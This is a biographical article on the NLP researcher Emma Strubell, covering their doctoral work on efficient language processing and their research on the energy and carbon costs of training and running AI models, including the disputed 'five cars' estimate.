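# Emma Strubell: career and research from UMass Amherst to Carnegie Mellon

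## Education, research posts and honors

Emma Strubell (they/them) is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the field of building programs that analyze or produce human language. They are the Raj Reddy Assistant Professor in the Language Technologies Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. People outside the field mostly know Strubell for one short paper, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). In it, Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum estimated how much electricity is used to train language models and how much carbon dioxide this releases.

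A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict words. Its predictions depend on its parameters, internal numbers that can run into the billions. During training, a program gives the network a piece of text with a word hidden, compares the network's prediction with the real word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this across the whole collection of text. After training comes inference, when the model answers a query or processes a text with its parameters fixed. Training a large model can occupy many chips for weeks. A single inference takes very little computation, but a popular model performs an enormous number of them.

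In much of their research, Strubell tries to make these computations more efficient or to measure the resources they use. On their homepage, Strubell describes the broad aim as making the best NLP methods work in practice for the many people who could use them.

### University of Maine and UMass Amherst

Strubell studied computer science at the University of Maine, with a minor in mathematics, and graduated in 2012. Their first research was unrelated to language: the honors thesis *Modeling the Spread of Biologically-Inspired Internet Worms* (Strubell, 2012) applied the mathematics of epidemics to malicious software. David Hiebeler, a mathematician who studies how populations spread over patchy habitats, brought Strubell into the project and supported it from a National Science Foundation grant. He co-chaired the thesis committee with the computer scientist Sudarshan Chawathe.

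A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a user's help. The worms in the thesis spread by preference scanning, trying addresses numerically close to the infected machine's more often than a random choice would. An address in IPv4, the older internet system, consists of four numbers from 0 to 255. Machines that share the first two numbers are often in one organization's network and run the same software, with the same security holes.

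Code Red II, which spread in 2001, made three-eighths of its attempts on addresses with the same first two numbers as its host, half on addresses with the same first number, and the remaining eighth on any address. Zotob, from 2005, began by probing only nearby addresses. If the first 32 attempts all failed, it switched to random addresses. If any succeeded, it kept probing nearby addresses until it had made 512 attempts.

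Strubell simulated both strategies with a "household model" from epidemiology, in which infection spreads within a household, within a neighborhood or across a whole region. Nested blocks of internet addresses represented the households and neighborhoods. Each simulated machine was susceptible, infected or recovered. In one version of the model, recovery was permanent, as when an administrator deletes the worm and fixes the vulnerability it used. In the other, a recovered machine could be infected again, as when the owner deletes the worm but keeps using the old software.

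Strubell's scans of real web servers showed that vulnerable machines cluster heavily in the address space, which preference scanning exploits. In the simulations, worms that favored nearby machines reached a higher peak of infection, but those that targeted almost nothing else spread more slowly. The ranking changed when recovery was permanent. Zotob worms that switched early to distant targets then spread faster than Code Red and reached a higher peak, while those that stayed local for long tended to run out of vulnerable machines in one cluster before they found the next.

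The worms did markedly better when machines could be reinfected, and Strubell concluded that users should update their software as well as remove the worm. That result is partly built into the model, since its first version assumes permanent immunity, but the simulation gives an idea of how much difference the update makes.

Hiebeler, Andrew Audibert, Strubell and Isaac Michaud published a journal paper on the same subject in 2017. By then Strubell was well into a doctorate on a different subject at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, in Andrew McCallum's Information Extraction and Synthesis Laboratory. Information extraction is the task of pulling structured facts out of ordinary text, such as which company employs which person. According to UMass Amherst's *Current Bio-sketch*, McCallum had been a vice president at WhizBang Labs, a start-up of the early 2000s that extracted information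 from the web. He is a fellow of the two main American societies for artificial intelligence and for computing, and he created OpenReview, a website that many machine learning conferences use for peer review.

The earliest papers with McCallum that Strubell lists in *publications* are from 2014. Two are about systems that fill a database of facts from raw text, and a third is about faster prediction, which became a main theme of the doctorate. The dissertation, *Machine Learning Models for Efficient and Robust Natural Language Processing*, is dated September 2019, two months after Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum's energy paper appeared at a conference in Florence.

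### Internships, research posts and Carnegie Mellon

Strubell has held research scientist roles at Google, Facebook AI Research (FAIR) and the Allen Institute for AI. Dated pages show that Strubell held all three alongside the Carnegie Mellon professorship for at least part of the time, and that at least one began before the dissertation's date. Short biographies make the three jobs look as if they came between the doctorate and the professorship. The formal biography on Strubell's website gives roughly this order, listing them after the doctorate and under the word "previously".

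Strubell's positions at Amazon and IBM were most likely internships. On the homepage, Strubell mentions time "as an intern and/or research scientist" at Amazon, IBM, Meta and Google, without specifying which role applied to each company, but the formal biography doesn't list Amazon or IBM among the research scientist roles. A 2018 paper on interpreting requests in the meaning language of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, is consistent with an Amazon internship, since Strubell wrote it with Vittorio Perera, Tagyoung Chung and Thomas Kollar while still a doctoral student. The homepage wording also leaves open the possibility of an internship at Google or Meta.

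Strubell's first later post was at FAIR, the research laboratory of Facebook, now Meta. The podcaster Sam Charrington, in *Environmental Impact of Large-Scale NLP Model Training with Emma Strubell* (July 29, 2019), introduced Strubell as "currently a visiting scientist" there. In 2020 the organizers of AKBC, a conference on automated knowledge base construction, introduced them as a visiting researcher at FAIR and an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon. Strubell had therefore moved to Carnegie Mellon by 2020, probably after Charrington's episode, in which Facebook is the only affiliation. A visiting post is usually temporary and held by someone whose main position is, or soon will be, elsewhere.

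When the venture capital firm Madrona announced a prize for the energy paper, it described Strubell as an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon and "a part-time Research Scientist at Google Research". Madrona said the paper was not quite two years old, which dates the announcement to about the first half of 2021. The Research Coordination Network on the Digital Economy and the Environment lists the same two affiliations in an undated directory entry.

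Strubell next took a post at the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organization in Seattle, by September 2022, when *Efficient Methods for Natural Language Processing* (Treviso, Lee and colleagues, 2022) listed Strubell under both the institute and Carnegie Mellon. Biographies disagree about whether this post continues. Strubell's homepage lists "Visiting Scientist" in the present tense, but its news entries stop in November 2024. Carnegie Mellon's profile for its 2025 Energy Week (*Emma Strubell*) describes the Allen post as current and the Google and FAIR posts as past. The formal biography puts all three in the past, as did a profile by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, in August 2026 (*Emma Strubell*). Most likely, the post ended in 2025 or the first half of 2026 and Strubell has not updated the homepage.

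Strubell is a professor in Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute. The university founded the institute in 1986 as the Center for Machine Translation and renamed it ten years later, according to its article *New LTI Director to Pursue Responsible AI at CMU*. The institute is a department of the School of Computer Science that grants its own degrees and also works on speech recognition and large language models. Strubell runs a research group there called SLAB and has taught a course on machine learning that runs on small devices.

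The "Raj Reddy" in Strubell's title honors a computer scientist who came to Carnegie Mellon in 1969. Carnegie Mellon University's *Portrait of Raj Reddy* records that he was founding director of its Robotics Institute and then dean of computer science from 1991 to 1999. Strubell seems to have received the named title after being appointed, since AKBC in 2020 and Madrona in 2021 both gave the title as just "Assistant Professor". The named title does not change the rank, and *Emma Strubell*, Carnegie Mellon University's page for journalists, still listed Strubell as an assistant professor in July 2026. In the United States, that is the first professorial rank, below associate and full professor.

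Strubell also holds a courtesy appointment, a secondary affiliation, in the Department of Materials Science and Engineering. Since 2017, Strubell has published with materials researchers on extracting from scientific articles the steps for making a material.

| Period | Position | Nature of the post | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| To May 2012 | University of Maine | Bachelor's degree in computer science, with honors thesis | Strubell |
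| By 2014 to September 2019 | UMass Amherst | Doctoral research under McCallum | Strubell |
| Undated; Alexa paper in 2018 | Amazon and IBM | Probably internships | Strubell |
| By July 2019, still in 2020 | Facebook AI Research | Visiting researcher; overlapped with the professorship | Charrington; AKBC |
| By 2020 to the present | Carnegie Mellon | Assistant professor | AKBC; Carnegie Mellon University |
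| About 2021 | Google Research | Part-time research scientist beside the professorship | Madrona |
| By September 2022 to 2025 or later | Allen Institute for AI | Visiting scientist beside the professorship | Treviso and colleagues; Carnegie Mellon University |

### Honors

Two of Strubell's awards are for doctoral work. *Learning Dynamic Feature Selection for Fast Sequential Prediction*, which Strubell wrote with Luke Vilnis, Kate Silverstein and McCallum, won an award at the 2015 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the leading conference in NLP. FAS counts this as a best paper award. Strubell's own publication list has "Outstanding Paper", which is the better label because the list reserves "Best Paper" for an award three years later. The formal biography's looser phrase, "best paper awards at ACL and EMNLP", is accurate even without the 2015 award, since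 Strubell shared two ACL awards in 2024.

Three years later, Strubell, Patrick Verga, Daniel Andor, David Weiss and McCallum won an award for *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling* at EMNLP, a large yearly conference on empirical methods in natural language processing. *The Ecological Footprint of Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2022) identifies it as the Best Long Paper award and notes that Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum later used the project's logs to estimate the cost of developing a model.

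Their energy paper won the first Madrona AI Impact Prize in 2021. Madrona created the prize for research from the previous two years that had an outsize effect on later research and commercial applications. The selection committee included Madrona investors, University of Washington researchers and Allen Institute leaders. According to the announcement, the paper had been cited more than 500 times in under two years.

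Madrona also had a financial interest in the subject. It had backed Xnor.ai, which fitted NLP models to low-power devices, and OctoML, which tuned models to run well on different hardware and had raised $47.6 million. The paper's recommendations included more efficient algorithms and easier tools for tuning models to hardware, which made a public case for the kind of products these companies sold. Madrona named both companies in the announcement, and the paper's citation count does not depend on Madrona's judgment. Still, a prize from an investor has a different meaning from an award by a conference committee.

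In August 2024, ACL gave its Best Theme Paper award to the paper on OLMo, an openly released language model, and its Best Resource Paper award to the paper on Dolma, the text collection used to train it. Strubell was the first author of all three earlier prizewinners, but was one of 43 authors on the OLMo paper and one of 36 on the Dolma paper. Strubell's name appears in a long alphabetical run on both, so the awards are much better evidence of the team's work than of Strubell's part in it.

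Strubell's most recent honor came in October 2024, when Business Insider put them on its AI Power List, its selection of the most powerful people in artificial intelligence. The entry, which Carnegie Mellon reproduces on its page for journalists, shows Strubell at a classroom whiteboard explaining the Jevons effect, in which growing use of a technology cancels the savings from better efficiency. The magazine presented Strubell as a supporter of progress in AI and quoted them: "GenAI training is a nightmare for energy providers."

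## Doctoral research on fast and accurate language processing

Strubell wrote about the environmental cost of language processing four years before the energy paper. In *Learning Dynamic Feature Selection for Fast Sequential Prediction*, Strubell, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) pointed out that a language program may have to process billions of documents, so its speed affects hardware budgets and the carbon footprint of data centers as well as waiting time. They measured only speed. Two of the three main systems from Strubell's doctorate get nearly the same accuracy with much less computation, and the third uses grammar to improve accuracy.

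### Dynamic feature selection

Part-of-speech tagging labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb, a determiner and so on. The fast taggers of 2015 used linear classifiers, which check features of a word, such as the word itself or the label just given to the previous word. Each feature adds or subtracts points for each possible label, in amounts set during training, and the classifier picks the label with the highest total. The tagger in the 2015 paper had 46 groups of features, and an ordinary classifier would compute all 46 for every word.

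That effort is unnecessary for most words. "The" is a determiner regardless of the words around it. "Hits" can be a noun or a verb, but in "two hits" the number before it shows that it is a noun.

The 2015 method adds the groups one at a time, in a fixed order, and stops once one label is far enough ahead. If s_j(y) is the number of points that group j gives to label y, the score after i groups is

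P_i(y) = s_1(y) + s_2(y) + … + s_i(y)

The tagger stops as soon as the highest score exceeds the second highest by a set margin. If that never happens, it uses all 46 groups and takes the highest total.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the margin is 10 and the tagger has reached "hits" in "two hits". The first group, the word itself, gives 14 points to noun and 11 to verb. Noun leads by only 3, so the tagger continues. The second group, the label of the previous word, adds 12 points to noun and subtracts 4 from verb. Noun now leads 26 to 7, so the tagger outputs "noun" without computing the other 44 groups.

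This only works if the partial scores are reliable. Ordinary training adjusts the points to make the final total correct, and an ordinary classifier did very poorly when Strubell and colleagues stopped it early. They changed the training to penalize every partial score in which the correct label did not yet lead by the margin, so that the early groups had to work well without the later ones. To order the groups, they started with none and repeatedly added the one that most improved accuracy on held-out text, until they had ranked all 46.

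They tested the tagger on *Wall Street Journal* articles:

| Tagger | Average groups per word | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups, ordinary training | 46 | 97.22% | 1× |
| Dynamic, margin 50 | 6.9 | 97.21% | 3.4× |
| Dynamic, margin 35 | 4.3 | 97.02% | 5.2× |
| Dynamic, margin 15 | 1.9 | 96.09% | 10.4× |
| First ten groups only | 10 | 96.88% | 3.8× |

The three dynamic rows come from a single trained model, so a user can trade accuracy for speed after training by changing one number. The last row is a useful check because some of the speedup comes from leaving out groups that hardly matter. At about the same speed as the ten-group tagger, the dynamic tagger reached 97.16% accuracy, with about 9% fewer errors. This gain is smaller than the headline speedups suggest.

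The method also made a grammatical parser 2.7 times as fast, with a loss of 0.04 percentage points in accuracy, and a program that finds names 2.3 times as fast, with F1 falling from 88.35 to 88.20. (F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.) But the method requires a model whose score is a sum over groups of features, and the neural networks then taking over the field do not compute scores that way.

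### Iterated dilated convolutions

Named entity recognition is the task of finding the names in a text and sorting them into types such as people, places and organizations. It depends on context. In sports news, for instance, "Boston" often means a team.

By 2017 the standard tool was a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. Usually a second network does the same from right to left. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so a 40-word sentence takes 40 steps in a row. This makes poor use of a GPU, a chip that does many calculations in parallel.

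A convolutional network combines each word with its neighbors, and it can do so for every word at once. The drawback is that it covers little context. If each layer combines three adjacent words, every new layer extends the view by only one word on each side. Strubell, Verga and colleagues (2017), in *Fast and Accurate Entity Recognition with Iterated Dilated Convolutions*, borrowed a remedy from image analysis. In a dilated convolution, a layer still combines three words, but it skips over the ones in between. The first layer uses the words 1 place away, the second those 2 places away, then 4, then 8:

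| Layer | Distance to the two outer words | Words covered with dilation | Words covered without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 15 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 31 | 9 |

Each layer adds twice its distance to the number of words covered, so four layers cover 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 words. The average sentence in a standard collection of news text has 23. No word is left out, because the second layer works on the output of the first, which already combines each word with its immediate neighbors.

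Adding more layers made the network fit its training examples too closely and do worse on new text. The team, which also included David Belanger and McCallum, instead ran the same small stack of layers several times, feeding each pass the output of the last. This widened the context without adding parameters. They also trained the network to give correct labels after every pass, so that later passes could correct earlier mistakes.

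The main result was that the convolutional network ran 14 to 20 times as fast as a recurrent network, with comparable accuracy. The recurrent network processes text word by word, then searches, also word by word, for the best sequence of labels as a whole. This search rules out impossible sequences, such as the end of a name with no beginning. On a standard set of news articles, the convolutional network was 14.1 times as fast and had an F1 of 90.32, compared with 90.43 for the recurrent network. That gap is smaller than the variation between training runs.

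However, the comparison changes two things at once, since the convolutional network also did without the search. Dropping the search made the recurrent network 9.9 times as fast, though its F1 fell to 89.34. With neither network using a search, the convolutional one was only about 1.4 times as fast, but its F1 was a full point higher. Its main contribution was therefore to make the slow search unnecessary. Dilation mattered little for single sentences, since an ordinary five-layer convolutional network scored 90.23 at 12.4 times the speed of the recurrent network with the search.

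The upper end of the range probably refers to OntoNotes, a collection with more varied text. There the network was 21 times as fast but scored noticeably lower, at 85.76 against 86.99. Strubell and colleagues attributed the drop to the longer names in OntoNotes, for which the search is more useful.

The method worked better on whole documents. When the networks processed entire news articles, the convolutional network scored 90.65, about the same as the recurrent network with search (90.60), and ran 8 times as fast. The paper also reports that it ran more than 4.5 times as fast as the recurrent network without search, but the speeds in the paper's table give a ratio of 1.7.

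Patrick Verga was Strubell's most frequent collaborator in these years apart from McCallum. Strubell's publication list has seven papers with Verga from 2015 to 2018, many about filling databases with information from text.

### Linguistically-informed self-attention

Semantic role labeling is the task of working out who did what to whom. In the sentence "The chef sold the restaurant with the garden to a rival", the verb is "sold", the seller is "the chef", the thing sold is "the restaurant with the garden", and the buyer is "a rival".

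Grammar matters here. In a dependency parse, a common way to describe a sentence's structure, each word has one parent. The parent of "with" is "restaurant", so the garden is part of what the chef sold. The parent of "to" is "sold", so the rival has a separate role. Researchers long assumed that a program needed such a parse before it could label roles. Then neural networks with no explicit grammar overtook the older systems, although many of the errors these networks still made involved attaching phrases like these to the wrong word.

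In *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling*, Strubell, Verga and colleagues (2018), including Daniel Andor and David Weiss of Google, built the parse into the network. Their system, LISA, uses attention, the central mechanism in today's language models. An attention layer represents each word as a list of numbers and computes a new list for it from a weighted average over all the words in the sentence. A layer has several "heads", each with its own weights, and training normally sets these to whatever values are useful.

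In LISA, one head has a fixed job. Training pushes it to put its weight on each word's grammatical parent, by treating the weight as a probability:

P(the parent of word t is word q) = the weight that t gives to q

For "chef", nearly all the weight should go to "sold". The later layers then receive a version of "chef" that carries information about "sold", which they use to assign the roles. Earlier layers find the verbs, and the network processes the sentence once for all of them, whereas many previous systems reprocessed it for each verb. The network outputs a role label for every word with respect to every verb.

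During training, the later layers receive the correct parse from hand-labeled text, whatever the head predicts, and they learn to rely on that parse. As a result, a user can replace the head's weights with the output of any better parser without retraining LISA.

These are the F1 scores on news and on passages from the Brown corpus, a collection of general American writing that differs from the training text:

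| System | News | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Previous best single model | 82.5 | 70.8 |
| Strubell and colleagues' network without grammar | 83.72 | 71.51 |
| LISA with its own parse | 83.61 | 71.91 |
| LISA with a separate parser | 84.99 | 74.66 |

LISA beat the previous best by 2.5 points on news and nearly 4 on other text. Grammar accounts for only part of this, since the team's own network without grammar was already 1.2 points ahead on news. LISA did no better than that network when it used its own parse. When a separate, more accurate parser supplied the parse, LISA beat the grammar-free network by 1.3 points on news and 3.2 on other text. With perfect, hand-made parses, its lead over that network was 4.4 points on the development data, which shows how much a better parser could still add.

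The separate parser used ELMo, word representations from a pretrained language model, while the networks in the table used an older kind. Some of the apparent benefit of grammar may therefore have come from ELMo.

### Grammar and pretrained models

The older representations gave each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. ELMo computes a new list from the whole sentence, so "bank" gets different numbers near "river" than near "loan". Pretraining on large amounts of text might teach a network much of a language's grammar without any parse, which would make LISA's special head redundant.

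Strubell and McCallum (2018), in *Syntax Helps ELMo Understand Semantics*, tested whether syntax still helps when a network uses ELMo, using an early version of LISA. With the older representations, LISA using its own parse led the grammar-free network by about 1.5 to 2.5 points. With ELMo in both, the lead shrank to about 0.3. Using a separate parser raised the lead to about 1 point on news and 2 on other text. The final LISA paper had similar figures for ELMo on the same data, but on OntoNotes the advantage almost disappeared, with scores of 83.36 against 83.23 on the development set.

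Strubell and McCallum concluded that grammar was still relevant. That was a reasonable conclusion in 2018, especially for text unlike the training data, where a parse gives the network stable information, though the advantage of using parses was already shrinking.

The advantage of using grammar shrank further with BERT, a stronger pretrained model from Google. At Carnegie Mellon, Zhang, Strubell and Hovy (2021), in *Comparing Span Extraction Methods for Semantic Role Labeling*, compared ways of turning a network's output into phrases. The simple method labels each word as the beginning of a phrase, inside one or outside all of them. The structured method first finds the phrase's main word, with training guided by grammar, and then its left and right edges. Without BERT, the structured method made 17% fewer attachment errors and scored higher than the simple one, by 85.61 to 85.20 on news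 and by about 1.3 points on other text. Adding BERT raised the simple method's score by more than that, 2.7 points on news and 8 on other text. The structured method then lost its advantage, scoring 87.86 on news against 87.93 for the simple method.

The structured method uses a parse only in training, so this does not test LISA directly. But the pattern is the same, and the most likely explanation is that BERT had already learned most of the grammar these systems needed.

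Grammar remained useful where labeled examples were scarce. Only about a dozen languages have role labels, while more than 100 have parsed text. In *On the Benefit of Syntactic Supervision for Cross-lingual Transfer in Semantic Role Labeling*, Zhang, Strubell and Hovy (2021) trained a multilingual pretrained model on English role labels plus a small amount of Finnish, with and without parsing as a second task. With 100 labeled Finnish sentences, adding the parsing task raised F1 from 60.4 to 67.2. With 1,000 sentences the gain was about 2.5 points, and with 10,000 there was none.

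Large pretrained language models have since replaced most task-specific systems of this kind. Given an instruction and a few examples, one general model can now find names or extract facts, but it needs far more computation per sentence than the taggers and networks from Strubell's doctoral research.

### Biomedical and materials science texts

Two projects from the same years applied these methods to scientific papers. The biomedical one aimed to extract relations such as which chemical causes which disease. Most systems examined one sentence and one pair of names at a time, so they could miss a relation when an abstract named a drug in its first sentence and described the liver damage it caused in its fourth.

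In *Simultaneously Self-Attending to All Mentions for Full-Abstract Biological Relation Extraction* (2018), Verga, Strubell and McCallum ran an attention network over the whole abstract. The network scored every pair of mentions at once, then combined the scores for all mentions of a given chemical and disease into one prediction. Like LISA, it processed the text once for all its predictions. On a standard test of chemical and disease relations, it had the best result of any model that did not use an outside database.

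Strubell did the materials science work with Elsa Olivetti's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and lists four joint papers from 2017 to 2020. Journals contain millions of recipes for making materials, but they are written in ordinary prose that a computer cannot easily search or compare. *The Materials Science Procedural Text Corpus* (Mysore, Jensen and colleagues, 2019) presents 230 of these recipes, which experts labeled as graphs. For "Heat the powder at 900 °C for 12 hours", such a graph would link the operation "heat" to the powder, the temperature and the time.

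This is close to semantic role labeling, with laboratory operations in place of ordinary verbs. The 230 recipes are a tiny sample for training and testing programs that could then process the rest of the literature. The group's longer-term goal was to have computers plan how to make a material. Its 2020 paper with Strubell and McCallum addressed that problem for inorganic compounds, using neural networks trained on published articles.

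## Measuring the energy and carbon costs of AI

### The 2019 estimates

Developers of language models rarely published how much electricity they used, so Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum had to estimate it. For *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, they ran several well-known models on their own GPUs for up to a day each and recorded the power draw. They took the number of chips and the length of the full training run from what the developers had reported. Two formulas turned this into energy and emissions:

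energy in kWh = 1.58 × hours × (processor power + memory power + number of GPUs × power per GPU) ÷ 1,000

CO2e in pounds = 0.954 × energy in kWh

CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, is a common unit for the warming effect of different greenhouse gases. The factor 1.58 accounts for data center overhead. In 2018, an average data center used another 0.58 units of electricity for supporting equipment, mainly cooling, for every unit that reached the computers. The factor 0.954 is the average emissions from a kilowatt-hour of US electricity.

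The chip maker NVIDIA had reported training BERT in 79.2 hours on 64 GPUs. The team put the power draw of such a system at 12,041.51 watts, which gives:

1.58 × 79.2 × 12,041.51 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 1,507 kWh

0.954 × 1,507 ≈ 1,438 pounds of CO2e

That is about 650 kg, less than the 900 kg the paper gives for one passenger flying between New York and San Francisco. The figure is rough because the formula assumes an average data center on an average grid, and the team measured power on a different GPU model from the one NVIDIA used.

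The paper's estimate for developing LISA, Strubell's own system for semantic role labeling, is more reliable because it came from complete logs. Over 172 days the researchers ran 4,789 training jobs, which used 27 years of GPU time. Training such a system once emits about 39 pounds of CO2e, but the whole project emitted about 78,000 pounds, or 36 tonnes. Renting the GPUs from a cloud company would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000.

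Few university groups could pay that, and Strubell and colleagues argued that the expense favored groups that already had money and kept good ideas from being tried. They proposed a shared, government-funded computing center for academics. They calculated that buying the hardware for LISA would cost about $145,000, less than half the upper cloud estimate, and later projects could use it too. They also asked authors to report training time and how much a model's results depend on its settings, and urged industry and academia to work more on efficient algorithms and hardware.

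### The "five cars" figure

The paper's best-known number, 284 tonnes of CO2e, is an estimate for a neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs to find a better one. That is about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel. Google researchers had run this search to improve the Transformer, the design behind BERT and most later language models. Many journalists, and Madrona's prize announcement, wrongly gave the figure as the emissions from training one AI model. By the paper's estimate, training one large Transformer in the ordinary way emitted 87 kg.

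The paper's layout probably contributed to the confusion, since its opening table lists the search under the heading "Training one model (GPU)".

To get the figure, Strubell and colleagues started from Google's report that the search took 979 million training steps. A large Transformer needed 84 hours on eight GPUs for 300,000 steps, so they scaled this up:

979,000,000 ÷ 300,000 × 84 hours ≈ 274,120 hours

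The formulas above then gave 656,347 kWh and 284 tonnes.

In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) used Google's internal data to correct the 2019 estimate. They found that the search had consumed about 7,500 kWh and emitted 3.2 tonnes, so the estimate was 88 times too high. Most of the error came from treating every step of the search as full-size training, which inflated the result by a factor of 18.7. To save time, the search had tested designs on a small substitute task and scaled up only the best ones. Google's more efficient chips and data centers account for the remaining factor of about five.

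| Computation | CO2e in tonnes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One large Transformer | 0.087 | Estimate by Strubell and colleagues |
| BERT | 0.65 | Estimate by Strubell and colleagues |
| Architecture search, 2019 figure | 284 | Estimate by Strubell and colleagues |
| Architecture search, corrected | 3.2 | Google data, Patterson and colleagues |
| GPT-3 | 552 | OpenAI data and US grid average, Patterson and colleagues |
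| One car over its lifetime, with fuel | 57 | Comparison used by Strubell and colleagues |

The correction is convincing, but the same paper shows how quickly emissions from training were rising. Training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, produced nearly twice the emissions mistakenly estimated for the search, or almost as much as ten cars over their lifetimes. Patterson and colleagues credit Strubell with suggesting they add data on such large models.

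Strubell replied in a Twitter thread that the 2019 estimates were "completely reasonable given the information we had available". They accepted that Google's numbers were more accurate and attributed this mainly to proprietary information, such as the carbon intensity of Google's data centers. That is only partly right, because although Google had better data on its chips and buildings, the carbon intensity it reported for the search, 0.431 kg per kWh, is almost identical to the US average Strubell had used. The largest error concerned how the search worked, which Patterson and colleagues conceded was hard to tell from the published description.

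In a 2023 podcast by Bender and Hanna, *The Murky Climate and Environmental Impact of Large Language Models*, Strubell said that Google had not disclosed the numbers, then objected when outsiders estimated them. The 2019 paper left the emissions column blank for Google's own chips because their power draw was not public.

The exchange took place during a wider conflict at Google, which in late 2020 was in a dispute with Timnit Gebru, co-head of its AI ethics team, over a paper about the risks of large language models. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that this paper used the 2019 estimates in its section on environmental impact. Jeff Dean, head of Google's research division, co-wrote the rebuttal, and Fortune (2021) reported that Gebru's supporters blamed him for helping to force her out.

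Strubell was working part-time at Google then. On the podcast, they said the Google researchers had asked for their feedback and wanted them to join the work, and that early drafts read like an "angry takedown". In the thread, they objected that Dean and Patterson, who were far more senior, kept bringing up an old estimate in public. Strubell wrote that dealings with the two men soon after joining in 2020 "contributed to my decision to leave Google". They gave no details, and this is their account alone.

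### Measuring models in use

The 2019 paper covered only training. *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022) reports that inference took about three-fifths of the energy Google used for machine learning. Strubell's later research measures inference energy directly, often with Sasha Luccioni, who was then at the AI company Hugging Face.

Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2024), in *Power Hungry Processing*, measured 88 models. They chose eight popular specialized models for each of ten tasks, and eight general-purpose models that could do several tasks. Each specialized model processed 1,000 inputs from each of three datasets, ten times over, on the same type of GPU, while software recorded the energy used. These are some of the averages for the specialized models:

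| Task | kWh per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|
| Sorting texts into categories | 0.002 |
| Filling in a missing word | 0.003 |
| Sorting images into categories | 0.007 |
| Generating text | 0.047 |
| Summarizing text | 0.049 |
| Describing an image in words | 0.063 |
| Generating an image | 2.907 |

Generating an image took more than 1,400 times as much energy as classifying a text. The image models varied greatly in efficiency, and the least efficient used about half a smartphone charge per picture. Generating text takes more energy than classifying it because the model has to run again for each new token (a word or part of a word), and the text it processes gets slightly longer each time.

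The absolute numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The text models generated only ten tokens per query, while a chatbot today may generate thousands. On the other hand, the models handled one query at a time, whereas commercial services group many together, and the measurements included idle power from seven unused GPUs. The ranking of tasks is more likely to still hold, since it depends on how much output a model must produce.

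The general-purpose models used far more energy than specialized ones for the same job, sometimes orders of magnitude more, even when the models were similar in size. Still, a company that replaces ten specialized models with one general model saves the work of building and maintaining the specialized ones.

Jared Fernandez, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, led a study with Strubell, Luccioni and others that measured energy use under more realistic conditions. *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (2025) reproduced patterns of real use, including conversations and requests for code, by grouping requests by input and output length. It compared different GPUs, serving software, ways of generating text and numbers of queries processed together. The right combination used up to 73% less energy than an unoptimized setup, but which methods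 helped depended heavily on the kind of request and the hardware.

The team also found that theoretical estimates are much too low. A common shortcut is to count the calculations a model needs and assume the chip performs them at its rated speed. But a GPU generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and it draws power while it waits. Even in training, where GPUs are usually busier, those used for GPT-3 reached only about a fifth of their peak speed, according to figures from Patterson and colleagues.

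Another 2025 paper co-authored by Strubell, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, led by Jacob Morrison, applied the idea of the LISA case study to much larger models. It estimated that creating a series of models with up to 13 billion active parameters emitted 493 tonnes of CO2e and consumed 2.8 million liters of water, including the manufacture of the hardware. Development before the final training runs had about half the impact of those runs. For LISA, development had cost about 2,000 times as much as a single run. The difference is probably because developers cannot afford to train a very large model repeatedly, so they experiment on smaller ones.

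### Disclosure and energy ratings

Researchers can take such measurements only on models they can run themselves, so for most leading commercial models they depend on what the companies publish. In 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 milliliters of water. Google Cloud said that counting only the active chips would have given a lower figure of 0.10 watt-hours. In an interview for Marketplace's *Is Google being honest about the environmental impacts of its Gemini AI* (2025), Strubell said that the reported figures might be incomplete.

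That caution is justified because a median leaves out how much energy the longest requests use, and nobody can calculate total energy use without an average and the number of prompts. Google's carbon figure, 0.03 grams per prompt, is also less than a third of what the same electricity would emit at the US average emission rate in Strubell's 2019 paper. The company probably reached it by counting its purchases of clean power, as Patterson and colleagues did for some models in 2021. On Bender and Hanna's podcast, Luccioni criticized the use of renewable energy credits in this kind of accounting because buying them does not undo the emissions from the power a data center used.

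In August 2024, Luccioni, Strubell and five colleagues proposed in *Nature* that AI models should have energy ratings like those on light bulbs and household appliances. A customer who needs a model to summarize documents could then choose an efficient one without measuring its energy use. TWIML AI's *Energy Star Ratings for AI Models with Sasha Luccioni* describes the rating system as Luccioni's initiative, so Strubell played a supporting role. Ratings would be most useful for the big commercial models, but rating those models also depends most on the companies' cooperation.

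Strubell is also an investigator in Carbon Connect, a project funded by the National Science Foundation that aims to standardize how the computing industry measures its carbon emissions and to reduce emissions from making and running hardware. They were in the writing group for the first International AI Safety Report (January 2025), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI that includes a section on environmental risks.

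### Rebound effects

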